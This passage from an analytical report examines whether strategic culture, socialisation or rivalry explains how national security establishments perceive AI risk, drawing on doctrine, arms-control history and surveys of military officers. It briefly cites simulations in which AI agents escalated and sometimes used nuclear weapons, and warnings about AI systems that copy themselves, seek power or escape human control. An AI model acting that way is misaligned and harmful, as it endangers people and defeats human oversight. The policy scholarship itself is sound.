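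Such experiences leave officials with assumptions they no longer argue about. In *Caveat Emptor* (2023), a set of lecture slides, Johnston reduces the most important ones to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how well violence works, and whether one side's gain always means the other's loss. A community that answers "very common", "very well" and "yes" is strongly militarist, and one that gives the opposite answers is close to pacifist. To find these answers, he looks for recurring metaphors, historical analogies such as Munich or China's "century of humiliation", and claims about cause and effect that everyone repeats. He also looks for claims that nobody makes, since people rarely write down what they take for granted. The American AI commission, for example, took for granted that there was a race.

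All three of Johnston's questions are about conflict between people, so an analyst who wants to explain attitudes to AI has to add assumptions about machines. One such assumption is Gray's view that Americans are "machine-minded", which helps them exploit new technology but can also lead them to seek a technical fix for a political problem. Gray also repeated a suggestion that Americans tend to take problems one at a time, while Russians see everything as connected. He admitted that almost all the research behind this contrast was about Americans and Russians, so it is no help with China or Britain, and even for Americans and Russians it is quite close to folk psychology.

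When a new technology arrives, officials interpret it with these assumptions. Gray wrote in *Out of the Wilderness* (2006), a study that the National Institute for Public Policy republished in April 2026, that the main function of strategic thought is to "make sense of the world for us". Jervis made a similar point about individuals, who see what they expect to see. In a strategic culture, colleagues share those expectations, so an official who misreads the evidence can't rely on them to catch the mistake.

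The last step, from a shared reading to an official frame, is the most easily disrupted. Johnston lists several things that can weaken a culture's influence on a decision, including standard procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality and the adversary's actions. A strategic culture can therefore exist and still barely show in a document, particularly when a new minister dictates the text.

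### One military revolution in three countries

The best case for the theory concerns an earlier technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, guided weapons, better sensors and computers made it possible to find and destroy targets far behind the front with conventional explosives. In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel made sense of this change. The three did not reach similar ideas about war, or at least not in the same order, although Adamsky pointed out that one would expect this of armed forces with similar technology.

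By the late 1970s, the Pentagon was developing weapons to strike Soviet tank formations deep in eastern Europe. American engineers were the first to build such weapons, but for about a decade American officers saw them as better tools for the kind of war they already planned to fight. The Soviet Union had far fewer of them, yet its theorists concluded early on that the nature of war was changing, and called the change a "military-technical revolution". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, was the best-known advocate of this view. Israel used the new weapons in battle before either country, most famously when its air force destroyed Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982, but it developed a theory of what it had done later than the other two.

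Adamsky explains this sequence through habits of thought. Soviet officers belonged to a tradition that prized grand theory and saw war as a single system, so they could reason about weapons that hardly existed. Israeli officers valued improvisation and distrusted theory. In the chapter *The US Revolution in Military Affairs*, he attributes the American delay to traits that include an engineering approach to security, a particular sense of time and a tendency to favor technology over strategy.

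The order of events is well documented, so this case is much better evidence than a general remark about national character. In *American strategic culture and US revolution in military affairs*, Adamsky asks why the American defence community took nearly a decade to accept that the Soviet assessment was accurate. Americans had the weapons, and their intelligence analysts were reading the Soviet writings, so lack of information can't be the whole answer.

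But other explanations fit parts of the story about as well. A country that is behind in electronics has good reason to think hard about what its opponent's electronics could do, whatever its traditions. Israel was fighting wars and had bought American equipment, so it had the need and the means to use the weapons early. American officers may have been slow because a new theory threatened existing programmes.

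Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, raised the further problem that the three cases aren't independent observations. Soviet theorists were reacting to American weapons, and Americans later borrowed Soviet theory. Culture may well be part of the reason the three countries differed, but each was also responding to the others.

If American habits have lasted, Adamsky's account suggests that the United States would deploy AI widely for years before its officers rethought what the technology means. Hegseth's order to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of release fits this fairly well. Russia fits less well, because its public record contains very little about machines that escape control, a subject that heirs of the Soviet theorists might have been expected to think about early and deeply. Their private work could be different. Adamsky's cases do not include China or Britain.

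The Soviet theorists saw further ahead than the Americans, but some of what later enthusiasts expected never arrived. Peter Mansoor, who reviewed Adamsky's book favourably in Foreign Affairs, noted that precision weapons and information technology had not completely revolutionised all warfare. An establishment that is quick to announce a revolution in AI might be unusually perceptive, or it might just be prone to seeing revolutions.

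### Russian deterrence and the same machine

The strongest application of the theory to AI concerns nuclear weapons. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) argues that Russian and Western officials mean different things by "deterrence", and that AI could make this difference more dangerous.

In the usual Western sense, a state deters an attack by threatening to respond to it. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" and suggests that the state acts before the enemy does. Since 2010, official Russian doctrine has described strategic deterrence as a continuous activity, in peace and war. The 2014 version added precision conventional weapons, information operations, cyberspace and outer space. The 2024 policy document stressed keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. According to Zatsepina, Western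 governments prefer transparency and mutual vulnerability.

She adds a Russian military idea called reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that he chooses, by his own reasoning, what Russia wants him to choose. It requires closely studying how the opponent thinks and decides, which would now include studying any software he relies on.

Suppose that Russia and NATO each use an AI system to judge from satellite images and intercepted signals whether the other is about to attack. In a crisis, Russia disperses its mobile missiles and jams some satellites to hold NATO back. If NATO's engineers assumed when they built their system that a defender waits and threatens to respond, it may classify these moves as preparations for a strike and recommend a higher alert. Russia's system then processes that alert, and both systems make the crisis worse even though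 they work as their designers intended.

Zatsepina calls this inadvertent escalation and distinguishes it from an accident caused by a malfunction. Human analysts can also misread an opponent, but she worries that AI systems would do so faster, that their operators might not be able to see how the systems reached a conclusion, and that commanders short of time might treat the output as objective.

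Several parts of the argument rest on good evidence. The doctrine is public, and specialists in Russian military thought broadly agree that *sderzhivanie* is broader than deterrence. In December 2022, Putin called for AI to be used at every level of military decision-making. Experts at a defence ministry research centre wrote in 2021 that AI should help analyse the situation when leaders consider using strategic nuclear forces, while officials keep the final decision. However, Zatsepina says that her analysis is conceptual and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Nobody has shown publicly that Russian doctrine has shaped the design of a Russian system.

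It is also unclear how much of the doctrine is cultural. During the Cold War, NATO, which believed the Soviet side had more tanks, also refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first and left Moscow to guess when it might. A state that feels weaker in conventional forces may favour ambiguity for that reason alone. Zatsepina herself relies on rivalry in the last part of her article, where she describes Russia's fear of falling behind and how its efforts to catch up create suspicion.

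Some of the danger might not depend on culture. Zatsepina cites war-game simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. If models escalate whoever owns them, two states with identical ideas about deterrence would still risk escalation. The cultural argument is that mismatched ideas increase that risk. This seems plausible, but no published experiment has compared pairs of states with matched and mismatched ideas.

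Even if the argument succeeds, it explains only one of the three routes to catastrophe. It could help explain why Russian and Western officials disagree about escalation, but it explains little about terrorists who design a pathogen with AI, or about AI agents that act for reasons of their own.

### American and Chinese command

Many claims about the United States and China concern how much their armed forces let subordinates decide. American army doctrine teaches "mission command", in which a commander explains the aim and leaves junior officers to decide how to achieve it. The doctrine tells officers to accept prudent risks, and so allows for some mistakes. In the People's Liberation Army, political officers share authority with commanders, and Party committees make major decisions collectively. Chinese military media have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation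 or make decisions in combat.

Western analysts have drawn two opposite conclusions about AI from these facts about doctrine and organisation. One is that China should be more cautious than the United States about autonomous weapons, because a party that will not trust a colonel to act alone will hardly trust a machine. The other is that China should be less cautious, because a party with little faith in its colonels may prefer machines, which obey orders and have no politics. Both conclusions sound reasonable, and whichever turned out to be true, someone could say it was predictable from Chinese command culture, which is the fault Johnston found in the early theory.

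American practice does not fully match the doctrine either. Senior officers have supervised individual drone strikes by video link, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Eliot Cohen listed traits of a traditional American way of war, such as a preference for the offensive and quick victory and a dislike of limited political aims. He then called this picture a "caricature", closer to what Americans think war ought to be than to the wars they have fought, according to Gresham College's *The American Way of War in History and Politics*.

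Analysts have long warned against mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreigners think as they do. Johnston warns against the opposite error, which he calls "maximum difference imaging". He considers relations between the United States and China especially prone to it. Americans often stereotype the Chinese as masters of deception who think in very long terms, and cite the board game Go, as Henry Kissinger did. Chinese writers likewise often describe Americans as bent on hegemony and their own nation as inherently peaceful. According to NSI, a research company that hosted a talk by Johnston in 2023, his advice is to be aware that any society probably contains several strategic cultures.

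The stereotype of the patient Chinese planner is also hard to reconcile with the CNAS judgement that Chinese haste makes an AI catastrophe more likely. CNAS had better grounds for its other point, that censors suppress news of accidents. Chinese officials concealed the early spread of SARS in 2003, for example. That is some evidence of how one-party rule affects the reporting of bad news, but it doesn't show how Chinese officers would treat an unreliable targeting program. The defence articles that Sam Bresnick read suggest that some officers worry about such programs much as Americans do.

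Johnston finds at least three strands of strategic culture in China. Some officials see conflict everywhere and fear ideological contamination from abroad. Others think in ordinary terms of national interest and sovereignty, and a third group believes that trade and international institutions can keep conflict in check. Chinese statements on AI could be sorted the same way. The Ministry of State Security's warnings about foreign spies resemble the first strand, military writing about better-equipped opponents resembles the second, and the diplomats' papers on human control resemble the third.

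Critics say this variety undermines the whole theory, because an analyst with three cultures to choose from can match almost any statement to one of them. Gray replied that he had never denied the variety. He wrote that soldiers, sailors and special forces each have their own habits, and that a national culture can still dominate. His reply is fair, but if China contains three strategic cultures, culture alone cannot explain which one appears in the official frame. Explaining that also requires knowing which agency wrote the document and who influenced the leader.

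### Lasting beliefs and sudden reversals

Another objection is that a change in strategic culture cannot explain how quickly the official American position on AI risk shifted. Gray insisted that culture changes slowly, and thought the word pretentious for anything that people could significantly reshape within a decade. Yet Hegseth's instruction to accept the risks of imperfect alignment came only fifteen months after Biden's request for "responsible speed".

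One reply is that some beliefs are more basic than others and change more slowly. Kerry Longhurst, who studied German security policy after reunification, distinguished basic beliefs about force, which hardly change, from doctrines and institutions, which change faster, and from everyday policy, which can change at once. On this view, Biden and Hegseth disagreed about policy but shared a more basic assumption that the United States must lead in AI. The commission that Congress set up in 2018 and the intelligence agencies in 2026 also took this for granted. Strategic culture is best at explaining assumptions like this one, which officials of opposed parties don't think to dispute.

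The reply helps only if the analyst says in advance which beliefs are deep. Otherwise, whenever a belief changes, the analyst can reclassify it as shallow. The American consensus also has a simpler explanation, which is that a country with a lead in a powerful technology usually wants to keep it. To distinguish this from the effect of strategic culture, the analyst would need to find Americans insisting on leadership where they had no lead to protect, or another leading power that did not much care about keeping its lead.

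A second reply is that a shock can change even deep beliefs quickly. After Finland had spent more than seventy years outside NATO, public support for joining rose from about a quarter to over three-quarters within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But this was a change in public opinion, and a theory of rivalry explains it at least as well. Gray's own example is stronger. He noted that Soviet ideology changed radically in the second half of the 1980s, and foreign policy with it, without a matching change in American military power. This is good evidence that ideas can matter independently of the balance of forces, but poor evidence for a slow-moving culture, since the change took only a few years.

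Johnston accepts that contact with other people can change a strategic culture, and he later wrote a book about China's experience in international institutions between 1980 and 2000. If officials can pick up new beliefs about force from the foreigners they negotiate with, they might also pick up beliefs about AI this way, and much faster than a nation forms a new memory of war.

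## The case for socialisation

According to the socialisation explanation, many differences in threat perception arise because people join a group, learn what its members take seriously, and come to see dangers roughly as their colleagues do. An official can pick up a view of AI this way even in middle age, from an instructor, a commanding officer or a foreign diplomat.

Socialisation overlaps with strategic culture, which survives only because older members of a community teach it to younger ones. But if strategic culture explains how officials see AI, most of a country's security community should share basic beliefs and keep them for decades. If socialisation explains it instead, two American colonels may disagree because one has spent her career buying weapons and the other has spent his negotiating arms control. An establishment's views may also change within a few years, as one cohort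 retires or as officials start to meet new people.

The Chinese record seems to fit the socialisation account. Diplomats, who spend their working lives with foreigners, wrote that humans must stay in control of military AI, while contributors to military journals wrote more about catching up with a better-equipped opponent. But diplomats write for foreign governments as part of their job, and they could produce the same papers without absorbing anything from those governments. Following officials who change jobs would be one way to separate what they have learned from what their agency's routines require. If socialisation is strong, they should keep their old views in their new jobs.

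### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

The most careful test of socialisation among security officials is Johnston's *Social States* (2007), a study of Chinese diplomats and arms control. It covers China's participation in four forums between 1980 and 2000: the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the nuclear test ban talks, the Convention on Conventional Weapons, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. China was new to such forums and had inherited a hard view of power politics from the Mao era, yet it accepted limits on its own forces that its material interests did not seem to require. Johnston proposed three ways in which contact through the forums could have led China to accept these limits.

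Mimicking happens when newcomers copy other members because they don't yet know how to behave. When China took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its diplomats had little experience of arms control. They learned how to staff a delegation and write working papers largely by watching the others. Nobody had to convince them of anything. But a government that sets up an arms control office to look like other delegations then employs people whose careers depend on arms control.

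Social influence means that a group rewards conformity with praise and status, and punishes refusal with criticism. The test ban is the clearest case. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would help preserve the American advantage. China stopped testing and signed anyway. Johnston argued that its leaders did not want to be among the few holdouts against a treaty that most of the world supported. They may still have thought the treaty was a bad deal for China.

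In persuasion, a diplomat hears an argument, often from someone he likes or regards as an expert, and comes to believe it. Chinese officials joined the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994 suspecting that other governments would use it to gang up on China. Within a few years, some of those who attended were defending this kind of multilateral security work to sceptical colleagues at home. They would have had much less reason to do that if they had only been performing for foreigners.

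All three mechanisms could put the words "loss of control" into a government document about AI. A ministry might copy the phrase from other countries' papers, adopt it to avoid looking irresponsible at a summit, or use it because its officials now expect machines to escape human direction. Only persuasion would change how officials perceive the threat. An analyst might tell the mechanisms apart by looking at what officials do when no outside audience is watching. Officials who were persuaded should use the argument in internal disputes and make some sacrifice for it, while those who conformed for status should lose interest once the group stops caring.

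Social influence also works only on governments that value the group's opinion. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Neither country seems to have suffered much for refusing.

Johnston's evidence is good by the standards of research on Chinese security policy, but it is thin. Olson (2012), reviewing the book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, noted that the book rests largely on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Readers cannot check what those officials said, and officials who explain their own change of heart may flatter themselves or the interviewer. Olson also pointed out that Johnston looked only at how China changed, not at how Chinese diplomats might have changed their counterparts.

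China sometimes resisted such pressure. It never signed the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although more than 120 governments did so in December 1997. The United States and Russia also stayed out, which may have made refusal less embarrassing for Beijing. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that great powers can resist pressure more easily when others do too. If Washington and Moscow dismissed the risk of losing control of AI, Beijing would find it easier to do the same.

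### The military profession

Most members of a security establishment never negotiate a treaty, but armies socialise them much earlier and more thoroughly than negotiations would. Armies take people at around eighteen, house them together, and promote those who turn out as their seniors hoped.

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that officers form a profession like doctors or lawyers, with a special skill (the management of violence), a responsibility to society and a strong sense of belonging. In his account, the work itself gives officers a common outlook. They are pessimistic about human nature, expect conflict to continue, and judge other states more by what they could do than by what they say they intend. Huntington also proposed that officers stay out of politics in return for politicians letting them run military affairs.

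The implications of this outlook for AI are unclear. An officer who judges capability before intent ought to take an uncontrollable machine seriously, even though nobody knows what goals it would pursue. But Huntington's officer also expects threats to come from other armed states, so he might see a powerful AI mainly as something the enemy will have. Because of the bargain with politicians, an officer who privately thinks the technology should be slowed down may also regard that as a political decision and say nothing. The absence of concern in military documents is therefore weak evidence that officers are not worried.

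The sociologist Morris Janowitz studied the American officer corps in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) and found more variety than Huntington's account allows. He distinguished heroic leaders from managers and technical specialists, and expected the balance between them to shift as weapons became more complicated. He also divided officers who had sworn the same oath and read much the same doctrine into "absolutists", who thought wars should end in total victory, and "pragmatists", who accepted limited force for limited aims.

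Janowitz is probably a better guide than Huntington to how officers view AI. His approach predicts disagreement inside the same army, for example between an infantry commander who wants a targeting aid this year and a test engineer who has watched it fail. It also predicts that views will change as the armed forces recruit more people who can program. Huntington's idea of a single military mind would make it hard to explain why officers disagree about AI at all.

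### Contact across borders

Officers from allied countries often study together. American, British and other staff colleges reserve places for foreigners, who spend most of a year with their hosts and go home with friends and a shared vocabulary. If this contact affects how officers think, allies should resemble one another more than their separate histories would suggest. A little evidence suggests they do. Lushenko (2026) reports in *AI, trust, and the war room* that a survey of senior British officers found they weigh largely the same considerations about military AI as the Americans he surveyed himself. But the two armed forces also buy similar equipment and face similar opponents, which could make them think alike even if their officers never met.

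This channel is narrow between rivals. Since 2000, American law has barred military contacts with the People's Liberation Army that would expose it to advanced American methods of warfare. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended most of its remaining military contacts with NATO countries. The officers who might have the most to learn from each other about AI accidents therefore seldom meet.

Unofficial talks between experts fill part of the gap. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series on AI and national security in 2019. Its leading figures included John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The participants could not commit their governments to anything, which made it easier to discuss awkward subjects such as which targets AI weapons should never attack. They also discussed definitions, since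 even "AI safety" is ambiguous in Chinese.

Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together mainly scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Six months later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its framework, which warned of future systems that copy themselves and seek power. Some of the Chinese participants advise their government, so arguments that persuaded them at the meeting could have reached the committee through them.

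The dates alone don't establish that the talks influenced TC260's drafters. Researchers had been publishing on self-copying and power-seeking AI for years, and the drafters could have read about them without anyone attending a meeting. People who accept an invitation to such talks also tend to be worried already, or at least willing to listen, so if they leave worried, that may only reflect who chose to attend.

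Even successful persuasion would have to pass through several people to affect a threat assessment. A scientist would need to convince a former official, who would need to convince a serving one, who would then have to persuade colleagues who had not attended. Serving intelligence officers rarely appear on the published lists of participants. The contact could also leave American participants less convinced that Chinese officials are reckless, and their own colleagues might then consider them naive.

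### West Point cadets and a mistaken algorithm

Three recent surveys examine what military people think of AI. The first covers cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025, and the members of the public in 2022 as part of a larger survey.

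Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

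Kahn and colleagues were looking for two mistakes. One is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which a person gives up a correct answer because a machine gives a different one. The other is unwarranted distrust, or algorithm aversion, in which a person ignores a machine that is right. They cite the USS Vincennes as an example of distrust. Its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

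The cadets over-relied on the AI much less than the public did. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

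Kahn and colleagues found no real difference in distrust between the public (45.1%) and the cadets (44.4%), although they had predicted that the cadets would do better. However, their measure counts as distrust every case in which someone did not switch answers when the AI was right. The public sample has 1,592 trials, about as many as one would expect if it covered all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch. The true rate of distrust could be a good deal lower in both groups, and the groups might differ.

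The best sign that training influenced the cadets is how they responded to information about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' responses are consistent with what West Point teaches them, which is to match their confidence in a system to the evidence that it works.

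Selection could still explain much of this, because West Point chooses its students from people who chose to apply. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance. People who can do the task have less reason to defer to a bad adviser, and people who are not paying attention may ignore the note about testing. The gap in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, they compared American cadets with members of the public from nine countries and did not adjust for nationality. They acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

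Military socialisation could also have explained the result if the cadets had trusted the AI too much. Kahn and colleagues began with two opposite hypotheses about over-reliance. Military life might teach people to trust machines, because speed matters and officers learn to delegate, or it might teach them to check. Predicting how cadets will behave would require knowing what their particular academy teaches.

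The study comes closest to threat perception in the cadets' answers to questions about AI in general. The cadets were more worried than the public about the dangers of AI, with net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) of 36.2 against 16.2. Yet they were far less inclined to call AI "sinister", at minus 32.8 against plus 6.9. They seem to have worried about AI as a tool that might fail, as one would expect of future officers. But the public had answered three years earlier, when most people had never used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the date makes no difference to a task about aircraft. That argument is fair for the aircraft task but much less convincing for opinions about the danger of AI.

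### Senior American officers

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers much further into their careers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. He reported nearly 100 usable responses in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, and cautioned that they do not represent the armed forces as a whole.

He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use. Suppose a landlord wants to know what tenants care about. If he asks them directly, they might give the answer that sounds sensible. Instead, he can show them many imaginary flats, randomly varying the rent, size, location and whether there is a balcony, and ask how much they like each one. If they rate flats with a balcony higher on average, the balcony must be the reason, because everything else varied by chance.

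Lushenko did the same with weapons. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko varied nine features: where the system operates, its purpose, its accuracy, how much humans control it, how many civilians die, how many American soldiers it saves, how much it helps the mission, who regulates it, and which other countries have it. The officers rated their trust in each system, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

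Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Trust was 0.31 lower for a system with the highest death toll than for one that killed no more than two civilians. It was 0.11 higher for the most accurate systems than for the least accurate, and 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those under shared control. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, though average trust was almost identical when the regulation was American. Officers did not trust a system noticeably more or less when China or Russia also had it, a result that anyone defending a theory based on rivalry has to explain.

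These answers come from people who know what military lawyers and safety officers would ask. Lushenko also found only limited differences between ranks, which he took as a sign of "strong professional enculturation", a concept close to what this report means by socialisation. The inference is weak because a sample of about 100 could easily miss a moderate difference between ranks. The officers could also resemble one another because the services promote people of a certain temperament, and Lushenko had no civilians to compare them with.

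The title refers to the war room, and Lushenko presents the results as evidence about decisions at the highest level. But the scenarios describe a technology used in battle and state the number of deaths, and in the Modern War Institute article he called the same survey a study of trust on the battlefield. Officers who want a human to supervise a drone strike may well want one to supervise a decision to go to war, but the survey didn't cover that decision.

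In a November 2023 follow-up, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, answered similar questions. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, especially when those systems helped the mission most.

There are two possible explanations for this. A career in the armed forces may make people cautious, because they see equipment fail and have to answer for it. In that case the cadets will grow cautious too. Or people who grew up with digital technology may trust it more and continue to do so, and the armed forces will become more trusting as the cadets replace their commanders. Both explanations involve learning from experience, but they lead to opposite predictions about the generals of 2045. Only surveying the same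 cadets again later in their careers could show which is right.

### Finnish staff officers

Finland has a small army and a long border with Russia, and it joined NATO in 2023. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on the country's General Staff Officer course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 officers who responded, 69% of those invited, had roughly ten to fifteen years of service. They rated six statements about AI and cyber warfare from 1 to 5 and could explain their answers.

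In most of those explanations, officers favoured using AI widely as long as people kept responsibility. Many rejected the idea that AI should make decisions about lethal force, though some thought it could issue an order when there was practically no alternative. Many said they would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had been well tested and they understood how it worked. West Point instructors would probably approve of these answers.

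The change over time matters more to the case for socialisation. One statement proposed limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025, Turunen and Keinonen found a marked shift in responses, most of which now favoured using AI as fully and widely as possible. Officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage, and that some governments are less restrained than Western ones.

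Socialisation allows this kind of change between cohorts, whereas a slow-moving strategic culture does not. But different people answered each survey, and between the surveys drones became central to the war in Ukraine and AI systems improved greatly. The officers may have learned a new view from their colleagues or simply from watching the war.

In the questionnaire, the officers were also told to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Social influence relies on this kind of approval by other members of a group. Since every officer received the same assurance, nobody can tell how much it mattered. Giving it to a randomly chosen half of them would have been a good test of Johnston's mechanism.

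The two researchers seem to share the outlook they are studying, though this doesn't make their data wrong. Both work at the Finnish National Defence University, where Keinonen, a lieutenant colonel, teaches. They conclude that a small nation "cannot afford moral superiority" over its enemies, and close by quoting General MacArthur on victory.

### Trust in a tool and fear of catastrophe

These surveys measured trust in military AI or willingness to use it. None asked whether AI might contribute to mass death or permanently escape human control, and an officer's answers are weak evidence of how much he fears such a catastrophe. An officer who trusts a well-tested program to identify aircraft might still believe that a future system could act against its makers. Another might distrust today's program because it often mistakes lorries for tanks, and conclude that such an unreliable technology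 is no threat to civilisation.

The surveys also leave out most of the people who write threat assessments. The respondents were cadets and mid-career or senior officers from two NATO countries. The samples included no intelligence analysts, no Chinese or Russian officers, and no ministers. At most, the results make it plausible that military education shapes how officers handle an unreliable tool.

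To study how officials are socialised into views of catastrophic risk, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think misuse, escalation and loss of control are, who or what would cause each, and what their government should do. The answers would need to be confidential, because otherwise researchers could not tell officials who have changed their minds from those who have only learned the approved wording.

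A study of socialisation would also have to question people before they join and again years later, alongside similar people who never joined. The social psychologist Jerald Bachman and colleagues did something like this with American school-leavers in a study published in 2000. They found that those who later enlisted already thought better of the armed forces, and that service brought some further change. A single survey of serving soldiers could not have separated the two effects.

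A staff college could get a quicker answer by giving half of a year's students, chosen by lottery, a week on AI systems that resist human control, perhaps with an exercise like RAND's. Researchers could compare the two halves before the course, just after it, and two years later, when the students have gone back to units where nobody talks about the subject. If the difference had disappeared by then, colleagues would have mattered more than the course. For expert talks, researchers could compare people who attended with people who accepted an invitation but could not get a visa.

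An American or Finnish college might agree to such an experiment, but the Chinese and Russian armed forces almost certainly would not. Outsiders will have to keep guessing what Chinese and Russian officers believe from their career histories and what editors allow them to publish.

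## The case for rivalry and relative power

The rivalry explanation holds that any competent establishment in Washington's position would describe AI roughly as Washington does, and that if the United States and China swapped places, they would soon adopt each other's frames. Culture and training might affect the wording, but one could explain the policy without them. This explanation requires much less information than socialisation, which a researcher can test only by finding out what officers privately think.

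This argument applies realism, the school of thought that explains what states do mainly by their relative power and the lack of a world government to protect them. Realists can accept that officials differ in upbringing and outlook. But they think governments that misjudge the competition between states suffer for it, so different officials end up making similar choices.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives a good example from the years after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so its leaders could tolerate small wars and revolutions on the Continent and wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear before stopping him. Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in grave danger if it waited that long. Metternich, its foreign minister, claimed a right to interfere in the internal affairs of smaller states, which British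 leaders rejected. Geography explains much of this disagreement, though British liberalism and Austrian autocracy probably played some part.

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. They cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset a president's plans. These cases show that events constrain leaders of very different outlooks, but they are weaker evidence about relative power, since a terrorist attack hardly changes the balance between states.

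### How defensive steps alarm a rival

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe and lead them to respond. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade, so it threatened other countries whether or not Britain meant them harm.

Something similar has happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China, which American officials presented as a way to keep them out of Chinese weapons. The Chinese government saw the restrictions as an attempt to hold the country back, which gave it another reason to make its own chips. American officials could then cite that effort as evidence that China wanted to dominate the technology.

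Officials who don't recognise the security dilemma tend to make it worse. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, citing the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

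The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair their own systems or break into someone else's, and outsiders who learn that the program exists can't tell which the owner intends.

It is much less clear whether AI favours attack. If the first state to build a very advanced system could disarm its rivals, waiting for firm evidence of their progress would be extremely dangerous. But officials can misjudge whether a technology favours attack. Before 1914, most European decision-makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, because Bismarck's wars had gone that way. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Their fear of waiting depended on a belief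 about technology that did not come from the balance of power.

### Leaders, followers and states far behind

Stephen Walt's *The origins of alliances* proposes a correction to the simplest realist theory, which is that states line up against whoever is strongest. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined together against threats more often than they sided with the threatening power, and that shared ideology mattered relatively little. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat from a state depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. The same American AI can therefore worry Beijing much more than it worries London.

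The security dilemma predicts that a leading country's reactions depend heavily on the size of its lead. A country with a comfortable lead can wait for clear evidence before it reacts, while one that is barely ahead has to respond to hints. Balance-of-threat theory predicts that the leader will watch a capable rival whose intentions look hostile. American intelligence agencies name China as the main US competitor in AI, and they would be unlikely to name Britain instead even if British laboratories caught up.

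A state close behind the leader in AI has to fear that the leader will use its advantage while it lasts. The rivalry argument predicts that such a state will race, support rules that would bind the leader, and distrust safety proposals that would keep it behind, especially if the leader already seems hostile. Chinese statements fit this prediction fairly well, since they call for self-reliance, human control and an end to technological monopolies.

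Military technology offers a parallel. Raska (2020), in *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies*, argues that the United States, China and Russia respond differently to the same breakthroughs because their priorities, resources and ways of innovating differ. He sorts countries into innovators at the frontier, adapters who modify advanced technology, and copiers. He described China as hoping to leapfrog ahead by absorbing foreign technology and merging civilian with military research. His account of Chinese industry predates today's AI models, but borrowing from the leader makes sense for any state that is behind, whatever its philosophy of war.

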